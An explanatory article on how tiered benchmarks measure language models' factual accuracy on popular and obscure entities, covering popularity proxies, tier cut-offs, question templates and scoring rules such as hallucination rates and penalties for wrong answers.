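# Measuring language models' factual accuracy on head, torso and tail entities

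## Facts, popularity and what a tiered test measures

A language model is a program trained to predict text, and people increasingly use these models to look up facts, such as who directed a film or where a scientist studied. Researchers measure how well a model does this with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with reference answers. The usual result is accuracy, the share of all the questions that the model answers correctly. In a tiered benchmark, accuracy is measured separately for three groups of "entities", the people, places, works and organisations in the questions. Entities are grouped by popularity, meaning how much attention each one gets. The most popular group is the head, the middle group is the torso and the least popular group is the tail. Models generally score highest on the head and lowest on the tail. It is less clear how much of this drop reflects missing knowledge,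 because a model can also get a question wrong for other reasons.

### From a triple to a closed-book question

A fact can be written as a triple of subject, relation and object. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel et al., 2019), an early study of factual knowledge in language models, gives the example (Dante, born-in, Florence) for Dante's birthplace. Databases called knowledge graphs store very large numbers of facts in this form. Research in this area often uses two of them, Wikidata and DBpedia, whose contents come from Wikipedia.

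A template turns a triple into a question. For each relation, the researchers write one question with a gap, such as "In what city was ___ born?", put the subject in the gap and keep the object as the reference answer. One template yields any number of questions, and the wording is the same for famous and obscure subjects, so phrasing cannot explain a difference between tiers. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built the PopQA question set this way from 16 Wikidata relations, and they accept any object that Wikidata lists for the subject and relation. Some entities share a name, as when two books have the same title, so in *Head-to-Tail* Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) added details such as the year of publication. They also left out facts that keep changing, such as a rocket's last launch.

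A model can answer such a question with or without access to documents. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, compared the two cases to exams. In the open-book exam, the system may search a collection of documents before it answers, a step now called retrieval. In the closed-book exam, it gets only the question and must rely on what it learned in training.

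In a closed-book exam, a model can answer only from its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training hides part of a text, has the model predict the hidden part, and changes the parameters slightly to make the right words more likely next time. After training on enough sentences that mention Dante and Florence together, the model tends to produce "Florence" when asked where Dante was born. It has no internal list of facts to consult. Roberts and colleagues pointed out that this procedure doesn't guarantee a model will learn any particular fact, and that their own model made up realistic-looking answers when it was unsure.

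Petroni and colleagues counted a model as knowing a fact if it could fill the gap in a sentence like "Dante was born in ___". They also noticed that for some relations, the same model did better with a different wording. They concluded that such a test measures a lower bound on what the model knows. The same caution applies to later closed-book tests.

### Why attention is so uneven

Popularity varies far more than height does. The tallest man on record stood 272 cm and the shortest 57 cm, a ratio of less than five, as Newman notes in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*. Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Value of Wikipedia as a Gateway to the Web*, studied a month of traffic to the English Wikipedia in spring 2019. Half of its 5.8 million articles had fewer than 42 views, and 90% had fewer than 894. The average was about 700 because a few articles were viewed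 so often that the top 1,550 received a tenth of all views.

Quantities such as web traffic, book sales and citations roughly follow what statisticians call a power law. If x is an entity's popularity, the share of entities near that level is

p(x) = C·x^(−α),

where C is a constant and the exponent α sets how quickly the numbers thin out. For most of the power laws found in nature, Newman puts α between 2 and 3. Take α = 2 as an illustration. Each tenfold rise in popularity then cuts the number of entities that reach it to a tenth. Out of a million entities with at least 10 views, 100,000 have at least 100, and only ten have a million or more.

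One cause is a rich-get-richer process. A paper with many citations turns up more often in literature searches, so it collects more of them. In the simplest model Newman describes, a paper's chance of receiving the next citation is proportional to the number it already has. Ratkiewicz, Fortunato and colleagues (2010), in *Characterizing and modeling the dynamics of online popularity*, found that attention to Wikipedia topics also arrives in bursts triggered by outside events. Links to the article on the singer Jennifer Hudson multiplied after she appeared on a television show, and doubled when she won an Academy Award. Almost every page they examined had a burst early in its life, and many got little attention afterwards. A popularity figure therefore depends on when it is measured. Notre-Dame de Paris, for example, had 4.7 million views in the month that Piccardi and colleagues studied,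 which was the month of the fire.

Training text is uneven too. Some facts appear all over the web while others appear rarely or just once, as Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) observe in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. This is why popularity matters to a test of knowledge. Page views and similar counts are a proxy for how often people write about an entity, and so for how often it is likely to appear in a model's training data.

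Churches can illustrate the three tiers. Notre-Dame belongs to the head. A cathedral known mainly in its own region, such as Ripon's in the north of England, would be in the torso, and a village church whose article gets a handful of readers a month is in the tail. Cut-offs differ between studies, but the head is tiny under any of the usual ones. In *LMEnt* (2025), which sorts entities by the number of hyperlinks to them, the torso and tail make up 99.7% of Wikipedia's entities.

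### One score, many possible mixes

A single accuracy figure is a weighted average of the three tiers:

A = w_head·A_head + w_torso·A_torso + w_tail·A_tail.

Each weight w is the share of questions that come from one tier, so the weights add up to one. Whoever designs the benchmark sets them, deliberately or by accident.

Results that Sun and colleagues reported in 2023 show how much the mix of head, torso and tail questions can affect a model's overall score. On questions about scholars, papers and journals, GPT-4 answered 15.8% correctly in the head, 10.5% in the torso and 3.9% in the tail. Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, answered 12.9%, 11.1% and 5.3% correctly. With equal numbers of questions in each tier, both models score about 10%. If 80% of the questions came from the head and 10% from each of the other tiers, GPT-4 would lead by 14.1% to 12.0%. If 80% came from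 the tail instead, Llama 2 would lead by 6.6% to 5.8%. Changing the mix alone reverses the order and cuts GPT-4's score by more than half.

Widely used question sets have leaned towards popular subjects. Natural Questions, a set of queries that people typed into a search engine, is often dominated by well-known subjects, according to *When Not to Trust Language Models*. TriviaQA comes from quiz-league websites, and Kandpal and colleagues found that its questions often concern facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents in the training data. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) make the same complaint about general benchmarks that draw on exams and trivia. They add that one overall figure can hide consistent failure on rare cases, as when a medical imaging system with high accuracy keeps missing a rare but aggressive cancer.

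It is hard to say what the right mix of head, torso and tail questions would be. One option is to weight entities by how often people read about them. In *Query for Architecture, Click through Military* (2018), a study of how people reach Wikipedia articles, the most visited 5.2% of articles received 80% of the views, so a test weighted by traffic would mostly cover famous entities. Another option is to count every entity once, in which case the head would have almost no effect on the score. Sun and colleagues argued that no existing benchmark represented either distribution well. The query logs of the major models and search engines are not public, and even the largest knowledge graphs contain little about obscure entities. Sun's team instead used equal numbers of questions in each tier and reported the tiers separately. The results therefore don't depend on how the tiers are weighted, although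 each tier's score is still an average over the subjects and relations its questions happen to cover.

### What a wrong answer can mean

Researchers who use a tiered test infer what a model knows from its answers. Sun and colleagues approximate the amount of knowledge in a model by its accuracy on simply worded questions, and they support this by showing that models understand such questions well and answer them consistently. When they asked ChatGPT the same questions again, 18% of its answers changed. The figure dropped to 1% once they told it to be brief and to reply "unsure" when in doubt, and showed it two examples. This consistency is good evidence that the answers are not just random, but weaker evidence that a model lacks the right answer when it keeps giving a wrong one.

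A model can also answer correctly without having learned the fact, for example by guessing a person's nationality from their name or by saying "red" whenever a question is about a colour. But most of the dispute is about wrong answers on tail entities.

One question in *Head-to-Tail* was who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996. The reference answer is Stuart Woods, but GPT-4 answered Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel with the same title. The simplest explanation is that GPT-4 had never learned about Woods's book. According to Badhe and colleagues, this happens because a fact's expected effect on the parameters during training is proportional to how often the fact appears, and later updates from more common material can overwrite the small effect of a rare fact. If this causes most tail errors, the remedy is more text about obscure things or a larger model.

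Alternatively, the model may have stored the fact but fail to recall it. GPT-4 might have completed a passage about Woods's career with the right title and still have given the more famous one when asked the question without that context. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that can say Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fails when asked which famous band played its first gig there. The paper calls a fact encoded if the model can reproduce it when given the text that originally came before it, and introduces a benchmark, WikiProfile, to test for this separately from the ability to answer questions. Sun and colleagues had already conceded in 2023 that a wrong answer could come from a failure to produce knowledge that the model holds. Accuracy doesn't distinguish a missing fact from one the model fails to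 recall, but the two need different fixes, because more training text does little for a fact that the model has already stored.

Some apparent errors are faults in the test. Roberts and colleagues reviewed 150 answers that automatic scoring had marked wrong on Natural Questions and judged only 62% of them to be real errors. In 20 cases the model had given the reference answer in other words. In another 20 the reference list was missing a correct answer. For example, when asked where the United States launches space shuttles, the model named a launch site at the Kennedy Space Center, but the list had only "Florida". The remaining 17 questions could not be answered without more context, such as the date on which they were asked. These figures come from one model and one set of questions, and questions generated from templates over a knowledge graph will have different faults. A fair comparison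 between tiers requires the faults to be evenly spread, and there is some reason to doubt that they are, since obscure entries have fewer readers who might notice a mistake.

Finally, a model may decline to answer, and accuracy alone doesn't distinguish this from a wrong answer. On academic questions about tail entities, GPT-4 was right 3.9% of the time and wrong 3.7% of the time. For the other 92% or so, it said it was unsure or gave no answer. Llama 2 had a similar accuracy, 5.3%, but gave wrong answers to about half the questions.

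A model may also decline questions it could have answered correctly. Sun and colleagues replaced one of the examples in ChatGPT's prompt with an answered question from the same template as the question being asked. Its accuracy in the tail rose from 9.5% to 15.4%, and its wrong answers nearly doubled, from 10.5% to 20.2%. Some of the new correct answers may have been lucky guesses, but the result suggests that some of what looked like missing knowledge was caution. Badhe and colleagues attribute such caution to the later stages of training, when a model can learn to hedge or abstain on obscure questions to avoid the penalty for being wrong.

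### The main studies in order

In November 2022 Kandpal and colleagues examined how accuracy relates to the number of training documents that mention both the entity in a question and the entity in its answer. PopQA followed a month later, with 14,000 questions on entities of widely varying popularity. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) divided its questions into head, torso and tail tiers. In February 2026 Calderon and colleagues distinguished the facts a model has stored from those it can state when asked. The tiers are still in use, and *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) applies them to long, free-form answers from models such as GPT-5.

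## How entities are sorted into head, torso and tail

Every tiered benchmark needs a popularity score for each entity and a rule for separating the tiers, but researchers agree on neither. Badhe and colleagues note that the literature has no single definition of long-tail knowledge, and that cut-offs vary so much that the same entity can be in the tail in one study and the head in another. *Head-to-Tail* is a good starting point because it has an explicit rule for all three tiers.

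### Cutting a ranked list into thirds

Sun and colleagues give every entity a popularity score, sort the entities from highest to lowest, and go down the list adding up the scores. If the sorted scores are s_1, s_2, … s_n and their sum is S, the entity at rank k has the cumulative share

c_k = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_k) / S.

An entity belongs to the head if its cumulative share is at most 1/3, to the torso if it is above 1/3 but at most 2/3, and to the tail if it is above 2/3.

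Their example has 12 entities, A to L. A scores 8, B scores 4, C and D score 2 each, and the other eight score 1 each. The total is 24, so the cuts fall at 8 and 16. A brings the running total to 8 and is the only entity in the head. B, C and D bring it to 16 and form the torso. The eight entities with a score of 1 form the tail. Each tier has a total popularity score of 8, but the head contains one entity, the torso three and the tail eight.

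An entity's tier depends on the rest of the collection. If A is taken off the list, the total drops to 16 and the cuts move to about 5.3 and 10.7. B now belongs to the head, and E and F move from the tail to the torso although their scores haven't changed. G also has a score of 1 but stays in the tail, because tied entities have to go in some order. Sun's team ran the procedure separately for each type of entity in each database, so books were ranked only against other books.

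### Traffic and density

Sun's team scored entities by traffic, the number of votes, ratings or citations each received, when the database recorded it. Good and bad votes or ratings counted equally. For other databases, the team used density, the number of facts or works recorded for each entity. The academic data come from Microsoft Academic Graph and DBLP, a computer science bibliography.

| Entities | Score | Head | Torso | Tail |
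|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb titles | Votes (traffic) | 767 (0.01%) | 4,113 (0.05%) | 7,536,482 (99.94%) |
| IMDb people | Votes for the person's best-known titles (traffic) | 34,903 (0.48%) | 87,645 (1.21%) | 7,111,496 (98.31%) |
| Goodreads books | Ratings (traffic) | 3,150 (2.31%) | 7,304 (5.35%) | 126,134 (92.35%) |
| Academic articles | Citations (traffic) | 1,827,710 (0.70%) | 9,386,034 (3.60%) | 249,311,539 (95.70%) |
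| Conferences | Citations (traffic) | 257 (1.63%) | 965 (6.12%) | 14,550 (92.25%) |
| Journals | Citations (traffic) | 225 (0.46%) | 1,266 (2.58%) | 47,546 (96.96%) |
| DBLP scholars | Works written (density) | 79,521 (2.44%) | 500,778 (15.36%) | 2,680,704 (82.20%) |
| DBpedia entities | Triples containing the entity (density) | 103,564 (1.30%) | 1,255,113 (15.77%) | 6,600,206 (82.93%) |

Each tier holds about a third of the total score, so the tier sizes also show how unequal the scores are. The 767 titles in the IMDb head have about as many votes in total as the 7.5 million in the tail, so the average head title has nearly 10,000 times as many votes as the average tail title. In DBpedia, the average head entity has only about 64 times as many triples as the average tail entity.

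All six collections scored by traffic have tails above 92%, while the two scored by density have tails of 82% and 83%. A likely reason is that votes and citations attract more of the same, in the rich-get-richer way that Newman described. Facts and papers accumulate more slowly, because somebody has to enter each fact and write each paper. The more uneven the scores, the fewer entities it takes to reach two thirds of the total. For a power law with exponent α above 2, the most popular share P of entities holds a share

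W = P^((α−2)/(α−1))

of all the popularity. Setting W to 2/3 gives the size of the head and torso together. At α = 2.3 they make up 17% of the entities, which leaves 83% in the tail, about the same as in DBpedia. At α = 2.1 the head and torso shrink to roughly 1%.

Some of the difference may come from the databases, since none of them supplied both kinds of score for the same entities. A catalogue that leaves out obscure works will have a shorter tail whichever score is used. IMDb lists more than seven million titles, including short films. The Goodreads data cover only about 137,000 books, and the head's share of those books is more than 200 times its share of IMDb titles.

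The popularity score for people on IMDb can place little-known people in the head. It is the sum of the votes for the titles a person is known for, so anyone credited on a very popular film scores highly. For example, Sun and colleagues quote a question about the year in which Debbi Datz-Pyle, known for *The Matrix*, died. It comes from the most popular tenth of the head, and GPT-4 replied that the answer was unknown. A score based on how many people read a page about Datz-Pyle, or on how many facts are recorded about Datz-Pyle, would very probably put the same person in the tail. This is one reason to be careful with low accuracy scores in a head made up of people, since many people who worked on famous films are not famous themselves.

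### From tiers to 18,171 questions

After defining the tiers, Sun's team wrote 423 question templates, one for each relation. DBpedia has 393 templates and 9,132 questions, films have 13 and 3,093, books have 4 and 3,000, and academic subjects have 13 and 2,946. The team wrote the templates for films, books and academic subjects by hand. For DBpedia, they showed ChatGPT a few triples for each relation, had it draft a question with a blank, and corrected the drafts.

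Besides relations whose answers change, they left out relations that were too vague to ask about, such as DBpedia's "see also". They also left out those that made sense only within one database, such as IMDb's average rating, and those whose answers weren't text, such as pictures.

The team also removed recent entities, because a new film has had little time to collect votes and may be missing from a model's training data. The cut-off year was 2015 for Goodreads and 2020 for IMDb and the academic sources. The team applied no cut-off to DBpedia, because most of its entries have no usable date and the team found in a pilot check that very few questions needed knowledge from after 2020. To tell namesakes apart, the team added details such as a film after an actor's name or a thesis title after a scholar's. These details also give a model another clue to which entity is meant.

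For each template, they drew equal numbers of entities at random from the head, torso and tail. This keeps the mix of relations the same in every tier, which matters because some relations are much easier than others. Kumar, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Question-Answer Generation for Long-Tail Knowledge*, point out that the side of the road on which a country drives has two possible answers, whereas "child" has about 800,000 in Wikidata. If one tier had more questions about driving, models would score higher on it even if they knew its entities no better.

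When the score is traffic, each tier receives a third of all votes or citations, so a test that draws equal numbers from each tier weights the tiers by their share of traffic. Within a tier, though, a random draw mostly picks entities near the bottom, where there are more of them. The questions therefore underrepresent the most famous members of the head, and a typical tail film is much more obscure than those at the top of the tail.

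The tiers test somewhat different things. Head entities appear so often in ordinary text that a wrong answer is unlikely to come from a lack of material about the entity, although the particular fact may still be rare. A model has probably read enough about torso entities to learn the basic facts, but not enough to guarantee that it did. Tail questions test whether a model has retained facts that appeared only once or twice in its training data. Some of the facts asked about may not have appeared there at all, in which case the model could not have learned them.

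### Other cut-offs and other tails

PopQA has no fixed tiers. *When Not to Trust Language Models* scores each subject by its monthly Wikipedia page views, v, and uses log10(v) as its popularity. On this scale an article with 10,000 views scores 4 and one with 100 views scores 2, so the enormous gaps at the top don't swamp everything else. For some comparisons, Mallen's team also measured popularity relative to other questions about the same relation, r:

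z = (log v − μ_r) / σ_r,

where μ_r and σ_r are the mean and standard deviation of log popularity for that relation. A capital city with an average number of views for a capital scores 0, even if it has far more readers than most film directors. A researcher can then draw cut-offs wherever they are useful, for example at 10,000 views or around the 4,000 least popular questions.

Mallen's team sampled PopQA's questions with extra weight on popular subjects, because otherwise nearly all of them would have come from the tail. They counted how often a subject's names occur in an 800-megabyte sample of web text and kept a triple only if this count, f, satisfied

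f > exp(8R − 6),

where R is a random number between 0 and 1. If f is a plain count, a subject whose names occur once has a 75% chance of getting in, and a subject with eight or more occurrences always gets in. A subject whose names never occur has no chance, so the most obscure entities of all are missing from PopQA's tail. The count also depends on names rather than entities. One question is about a film called *Black*, and a match on that title would include every use of the word at the start of a sentence. Once the set had 2,000 triples for a relation, the team stopped adding more.

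EntityQuestions, an earlier question set, measures popularity by the number of hyperlinks to an entity on Wikipedia. According to Mallen's team, its questions are mostly about less popular entities than PopQA's, so an average score on EntityQuestions is closer to a tail score.

A simpler method uses rank alone, for example by calling the most viewed 20% of pages the head and the least viewed 20% the tail. The tiers then have fixed sizes however uneven the traffic is. The result differs sharply from cumulative thirds. In the month of Wikipedia traffic that Piccardi and colleagues studied, an article with 900 views was just inside the top tenth, so ranking would put it in the head. In the 2018 study of how readers reach Wikipedia, 5.2% of articles received 80% of the views. With traffic that uneven, cumulative thirds would put all the remaining articles in the tail, including one just inside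 the top tenth.

Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues (2026), in *TailNLG*, used an 80/20 rule, often called a Pareto cut-off. Their benchmark tests how well models turn triples into sentences in English, Italian and Spanish. For each category, such as artists, they took 20,000 Wikidata entities and looked for the number of claims (Wikidata's name for recorded facts) that separates the top 20% of entities, assumed to hold 80% of all claims, from the rest. If n_i is the number of claims for entity i, the cut-off t is the value at which

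Σ(n_i for entities with n_i ≥ t) = 0.8 · Σ(n_i for all entities).

Entities at or above the cut-off t, such as London and Google, are the head, and there is no torso. A long-tail entity must fall below t and have a Wikipedia page in only one of the three languages, as the Turkish cartoonist Doğan Güzel does. An entity with few claims but pages in two of the languages is in neither group. The top 20% of entities hold 80% of the claims only when the exponent α is about 2.16. At α = 2.3 they hold about 69%, so the 20% and 80% criteria give different cut-offs.

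*Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) again scores entities by their number of Wikidata statements, but uses fixed numbers as boundaries. Entities with at least 50 statements form the high bucket (5% of the collection), those with 20 to 49 form the middle bucket (33%), and those with 10 to 19 form the low bucket (62%). Giordano and Razniewski had already excluded short Wikipedia articles and entities with fewer than 10 statements. They wanted the buckets to grow exponentially from high to low, but the middle bucket is nearly seven times as large as the high one, and the low bucket is less than twice as large as the middle one.

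Kumar and colleagues also counted facts in Wikidata, but compared only two kinds of tail. Their "coarse-tail" entities are the subject of between 15 and 100 triples, and their "fine-tail" entities of fewer than three. They acknowledged that such bounds have to be arbitrary. An entity with 60 recorded facts is in the coarse tail for Kumar's team but among the top 5% for Giordano and Razniewski. An entity with two facts is in Kumar's fine tail, but *Beyond Questions* leaves it out. The two studies' tail populations hardly overlap, so their tail scores should not be compared directly.

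### How well the stand-ins agree

The choice of cut-off would matter less if every popularity score ranked entities in roughly the same order. Two studies from 2026 tested whether they do, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two scores rank entities identically and 0 when their rankings are unrelated.

In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared three scores for 35,868 entities: the number of facts in their knowledge graph with the entity as object, the number of times its name appears in a sample of 200,000 English Wikipedia articles, and its page views in 2024. The correlations were positive but weak, at 0.31 between facts and mentions, 0.24 between facts and page views, and 0.35 between page views and mentions. Agreement was better at the top, where eight of the ten most mentioned entities were also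 in the top tenth by number of facts. The comparison left out about 40% of the entities matched to Wikidata because at least one of their scores was zero, so it provides little evidence about the most obscure entities.

ESPN, Dell Technologies and assembly language are extreme cases of disagreement between the scores. Each is the object of at least 15 facts in the graph, compared with an average of about four, but appears only once in the text sample. ESPN would be near the head by density and at the bottom of the tail by text. Zhang and colleagues took such cases as evidence that the scores measure different things, but the name matching probably missed most mentions of ESPN, because articles about American sport mention the network often and it was found only once in about 100 million tokens (words or parts of words). *LMEnt* documents this difficulty with the Buffalo Bills, a football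 team that articles also call "Buffalo", "the Bills" or "the team". Searches for the full name miss these mentions, and searches for the short forms also find the city and the animal.

Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) provide the best comparison with real training data in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*. They counted mentions of entities in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train the open OLMo models and compared the counts with Wikipedia page views from mid-2015 to the end of 2024. They sampled 5,000 entities for each of five types (people, places, organisations, works of art and products) and kept the 200 with the most mentions and the 200 with the fewest.

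Across all 2,000 entities, the correlation between mentions and page views averaged 0.76. It was highest for places (0.83) and people (0.82) and lowest for products (0.69). It fell to 0.41 within the most mentioned group and to 0.10 within the least mentioned group. For obscure people it was 0.003, so page views did not predict which of them appeared more often in the training data.

The high overall correlation is partly due to the study's design. Mozafari and colleagues kept only the two ends of the range and left out the middle, where the torso would be, which made it easy to tell the groups apart by page views. The design also partly explains the low correlations within each group, since correlations tend to shrink when all the entities are similar. Page views seem good enough to separate a head from a tail, but there is little support for using them to rank entities within the tail,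 or for treating a small difference in views as a difference in exposure.

Mozafari's team also asked the OLMo models which of two entities was more popular and built a ranking from the answers. For the larger model, this ranking had a correlation of 0.80 with the training counts overall and 0.31 among the least mentioned entities, both higher than for page views. A model's own ranking may therefore be a useful substitute for these counts when its training data are secret. But the answers of the model being tested would then affect which questions count as hard.

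Another response is to combine several scores. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark for made-up answers, uses page views, links from other entities, neighbours in the knowledge graph and the length of the entity's Wikipedia page. It also weights each type of entity by the average score on questions about that type. This weighting may improve predictions of difficulty, but it bases the popularity score partly on past performance, so a correlation between popularity and performance would be less surprising. Some benchmarks go further and define their tiers by which models can answer the questions.

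### Popular entities and popular facts

All these methods measure the popularity of an entity, but each question is about a single fact. Far more people have written that Paris is the capital of France than have written about its population in 1911. If the tier depended only on the popularity of Paris, both facts would be in the head.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), a benchmark for estimating the size of closed models from the facts they know, provides evidence of this gap. It measures an entity's prominence by the number of Wikipedia language editions with an article on it. This number correlated at 0.50 with whether models recognised the entity, but it was a much weaker predictor of whether they knew dates. A town's founding year typically appears once, in the history section of its article, while news about the town's weather, sport and transport doesn't mention the year. More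 text about the town therefore adds little about its founding.

A benchmark can also measure the popularity of the relation. Sun and colleagues ranked DBpedia's relations by the number of triples that use them and cut the list into thirds as before. They found no consistent pattern across models. GPT-4 correctly answered 42.9% of questions about head and torso relations and 36.8% of those about tail relations, but ChatGPT did slightly better on the tail, with 22.3% against 18.6%. One reason they give is that tail relations are often recorded for head entities. The test was also uneven, with 522 questions about head and torso relations and 8,610 about tail ones.

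Popularity can also be measured by a fact's answer, or object. Zhang and colleagues call a fact popular when many other facts have the same object, so the fact that an American village is in the United States is popular even if few people have heard of the village. Sun's team measure an entity's popularity by counting every triple that contains it, while Kumar's team count only those in which it is the subject. The United States scores highly on all of these counts, but a minor politician with a detailed entry may be the subject of many triples and the object of almost none.

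Kandpal and colleagues counted the training texts that mention both the subject and the answer, which measures the popularity of the fact itself more closely. *LMEnt* found that this count tracked its model's accuracy on PopQA better than page views for the subject or the answer, or the number of passages mentioning either one alone. Such counts require access to the training data, which the developers of most leading models don't release. Page views and the number of facts recorded about an entity remain the usual substitutes, but many facts about the head entities they identify appear in very few texts.

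## How answers are scored in each tier

After sorting questions into tiers, researchers have to grade the answers and turn the grades into a score. Sun and colleagues place each answer in one of three groups. Accuracy, A, is the share of a tier's questions that the model answers correctly. The wrong-answer rate, H, is the share it answers wrongly, including answers that are only partly wrong. The missing rate, M, is the share for which it replies "unsure" or gives no answer. Every question falls into exactly one group, so

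A + H + M = 100%.

Sun's team calls H the hallucination rate, but other benchmarks use that name for different ratios. A, H and M all depend on the prompt.

### How the prompt affects the answers

The *Head-to-Tail* prompt asks for a brief answer, or "unsure", and includes two examples. One asks for the capital of China and gives the answer "Beijing". The other asks for the capital of Wernythedia, a country that doesn't exist, and gives the answer "unsure". Brief answers are easier to grade, and a program can find M by counting the "unsure" and empty replies.

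Asking for short answers also cut the share of ChatGPT's answers that changed on a second attempt from 18% to 4%, which is most of the total fall to 1%. In a hand check of 150 questions, removing the "unsure" option raised ChatGPT's wrong-answer rate by 13 percentage points, so a wrong-answer rate means little without the prompt that produced it. The form of the question mattered less, as turning the film questions into sentences with a blank at the end changed ChatGPT's accuracy by half a point or less in every tier.

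Replacing the question about China with an answered question from the same template as the test question had the largest effect. In the head, accuracy rose by 8.9 points and the wrong-answer rate by 7.5, and both also rose in the tail. If ChatGPT's earlier answers stayed the same, the additional answers, which it had withheld under the original prompt, were correct 54% of the time in the head and 38% in the tail. The answers it gave under the original prompt were correct 63% and 48% of the time.

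GPT-4 behaved similarly when Sun's team told it to give its best guess. On questions about films and people in film from the most popular tenth of the head, its accuracy rose from 63.5% to 68.8% and its wrong-answer rate rose from 13.5% to 16.7%. It still declined to answer 15% of the questions.

Sun's team kept the original prompt to measure what a model knows with confidence. ChatGPT's accuracy fell from head to torso to tail under every prompt they compared, so the order of the tiers seems fairly reliable. Accuracy within a tier depends much more on the prompt.

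### One set of answers, several scores

Researchers can combine A, H and M in several ways. Accuracy when answering, A/(A + H), leaves out the questions a model declined. A simple penalised score, A − H, subtracts a point for each wrong answer. The ratio H/(H + M) shows how often the model gave a wrong answer when it failed to give the right one. The table gives all three measures for GPT-4 and Llama 2 across all subjects, calculated from results Sun's team published in 2023.

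| Score | GPT-4, head | GPT-4, tail | Llama 2, head | Llama 2, tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, A | 40.3% | 19.0% | 16.2% | 6.1% |
| Wrong-answer rate, H | 23.3% | 15.9% | 30.3% | 38.6% |
| Missing rate, M | 36.3% | 65.1% | 53.5% | 55.4% |
| Accuracy when answering, A/(A + H) | 63.4% | 54.4% | 34.8% | 13.6% |
| Penalised score, A − H | 17.0 | 3.1 | −14.1 | −32.5 |
| Wrong answers among questions not answered correctly, H/(H + M) | 39.1% | 19.6% | 36.2% | 41.1% |

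GPT-4's accuracy across all questions more than halved from the head to the tail, mostly because it attempted only 35% of the tail questions, compared with 64% of the head questions. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell less, from about 63% to 54%. This smaller drop probably understates how much worse GPT-4 is on the tail. It presumably attempted the tail questions that were easiest for it, and the experiments with ChatGPT suggest that its answers to the questions it skipped would have been less reliable.

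Llama 2 attempted nearly as many questions in the tail as in the head, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 35% to 14%. Its rate of wrong answers therefore rose from head to tail, while GPT-4's fell. Sun's team suspect that the difference comes from how the models assess their own confidence, since a model that detects when it lacks a fact will decline more often. Whether a model makes up more about obscure entities than about famous ones varies by model and can't be inferred from a fall in accuracy alone.

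### Three ratios called the hallucination rate

Two other benchmarks define "hallucination rate" differently from Sun and from each other. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines it as H/(A + H), the share of attempted answers that are wrong. In AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, it is roughly H/(H + M).

The choice of definition can greatly change a model's hallucination rate. Bang and colleagues tested models on 5,000 short questions generated from Wikipedia. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 52.6% correctly, declined 4.1% and got 43.3% wrong. Its hallucination rate is 43% by Sun's definition, 45% by Bang's and 91% by the AA-Omniscience formula. The largest Llama 3.1 model answered 31.6% correctly and declined 56.8%, so its rates by the same three measures are 12%, 27% and 17%.

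The newsletter article *independent ai testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* misstates the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which under that definition would add up to 142% of the questions. The correct denominator is the questions the model did not answer correctly, so Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave wrong answers to 88% of the remaining 46%, or about 40% of all questions.

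### AA-Omniscience and F1

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a set of specialist questions on subjects such as law, health and software. They did not sort them by popularity, but their scoring can be applied to any tier. Their prompt tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A model judge, meaning a language model that compares each answer with the reference answer, then marks it correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the numbers of answers with these grades are c, p, i and a, the main score is

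index = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

and the hallucination rate is

i / (p + i + a).

If no answers are partly correct, the index equals A − H in percentage points. Partly correct answers have their own grade because a reply may be less precise than the reference. For example, if the correct energy content of a type of coal is 24.8, "25" is partly correct. Partly correct answers neither raise nor lower the index. Sun's team count partly wrong answers in H, so the two benchmarks can also score the same reply differently.

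In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest index at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, so given its index it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or 69% of those it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's index and its hallucination rate of only 11% imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and left most of the rest unanswered. On accuracy alone, Fable 5.1 would lead Gemini 4 Carbon by about nine points. If each wrong answer lost half a point, a possible change that Jackson and colleagues suggest, the two models would be about level.

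These scores can't be compared with those from 2025. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000, and the company removed the ones that had become too easy.

The penalty also determines when guessing pays. Suppose a wrong answer costs k points, a correct one earns one point and declining earns nothing. A guess with probability q of being right gains q − k(1 − q) points on average, which is positive when

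q > k / (1 + k).

With the full penalty of one point, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a half-point penalty, the threshold falls to about 33%, and with no penalty the model should always guess.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, a set of 1,000 short factual questions, use a milder score called F1. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy when answering, a kind of average that stays close to the smaller number. With A and H written as fractions, it simplifies to

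F1 = 2A / (1 + A + H).

A model that declines every question gets an F1 of zero, and wrong answers lower the score but can't take it below zero. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on training a model that reports F1 among its tests, says that abstaining hurts a model's score but doesn't ruin it. In the table, GPT-4 has an F1 of 49% in the head and 28% in the tail, and Llama 2 has 22% and 8%.

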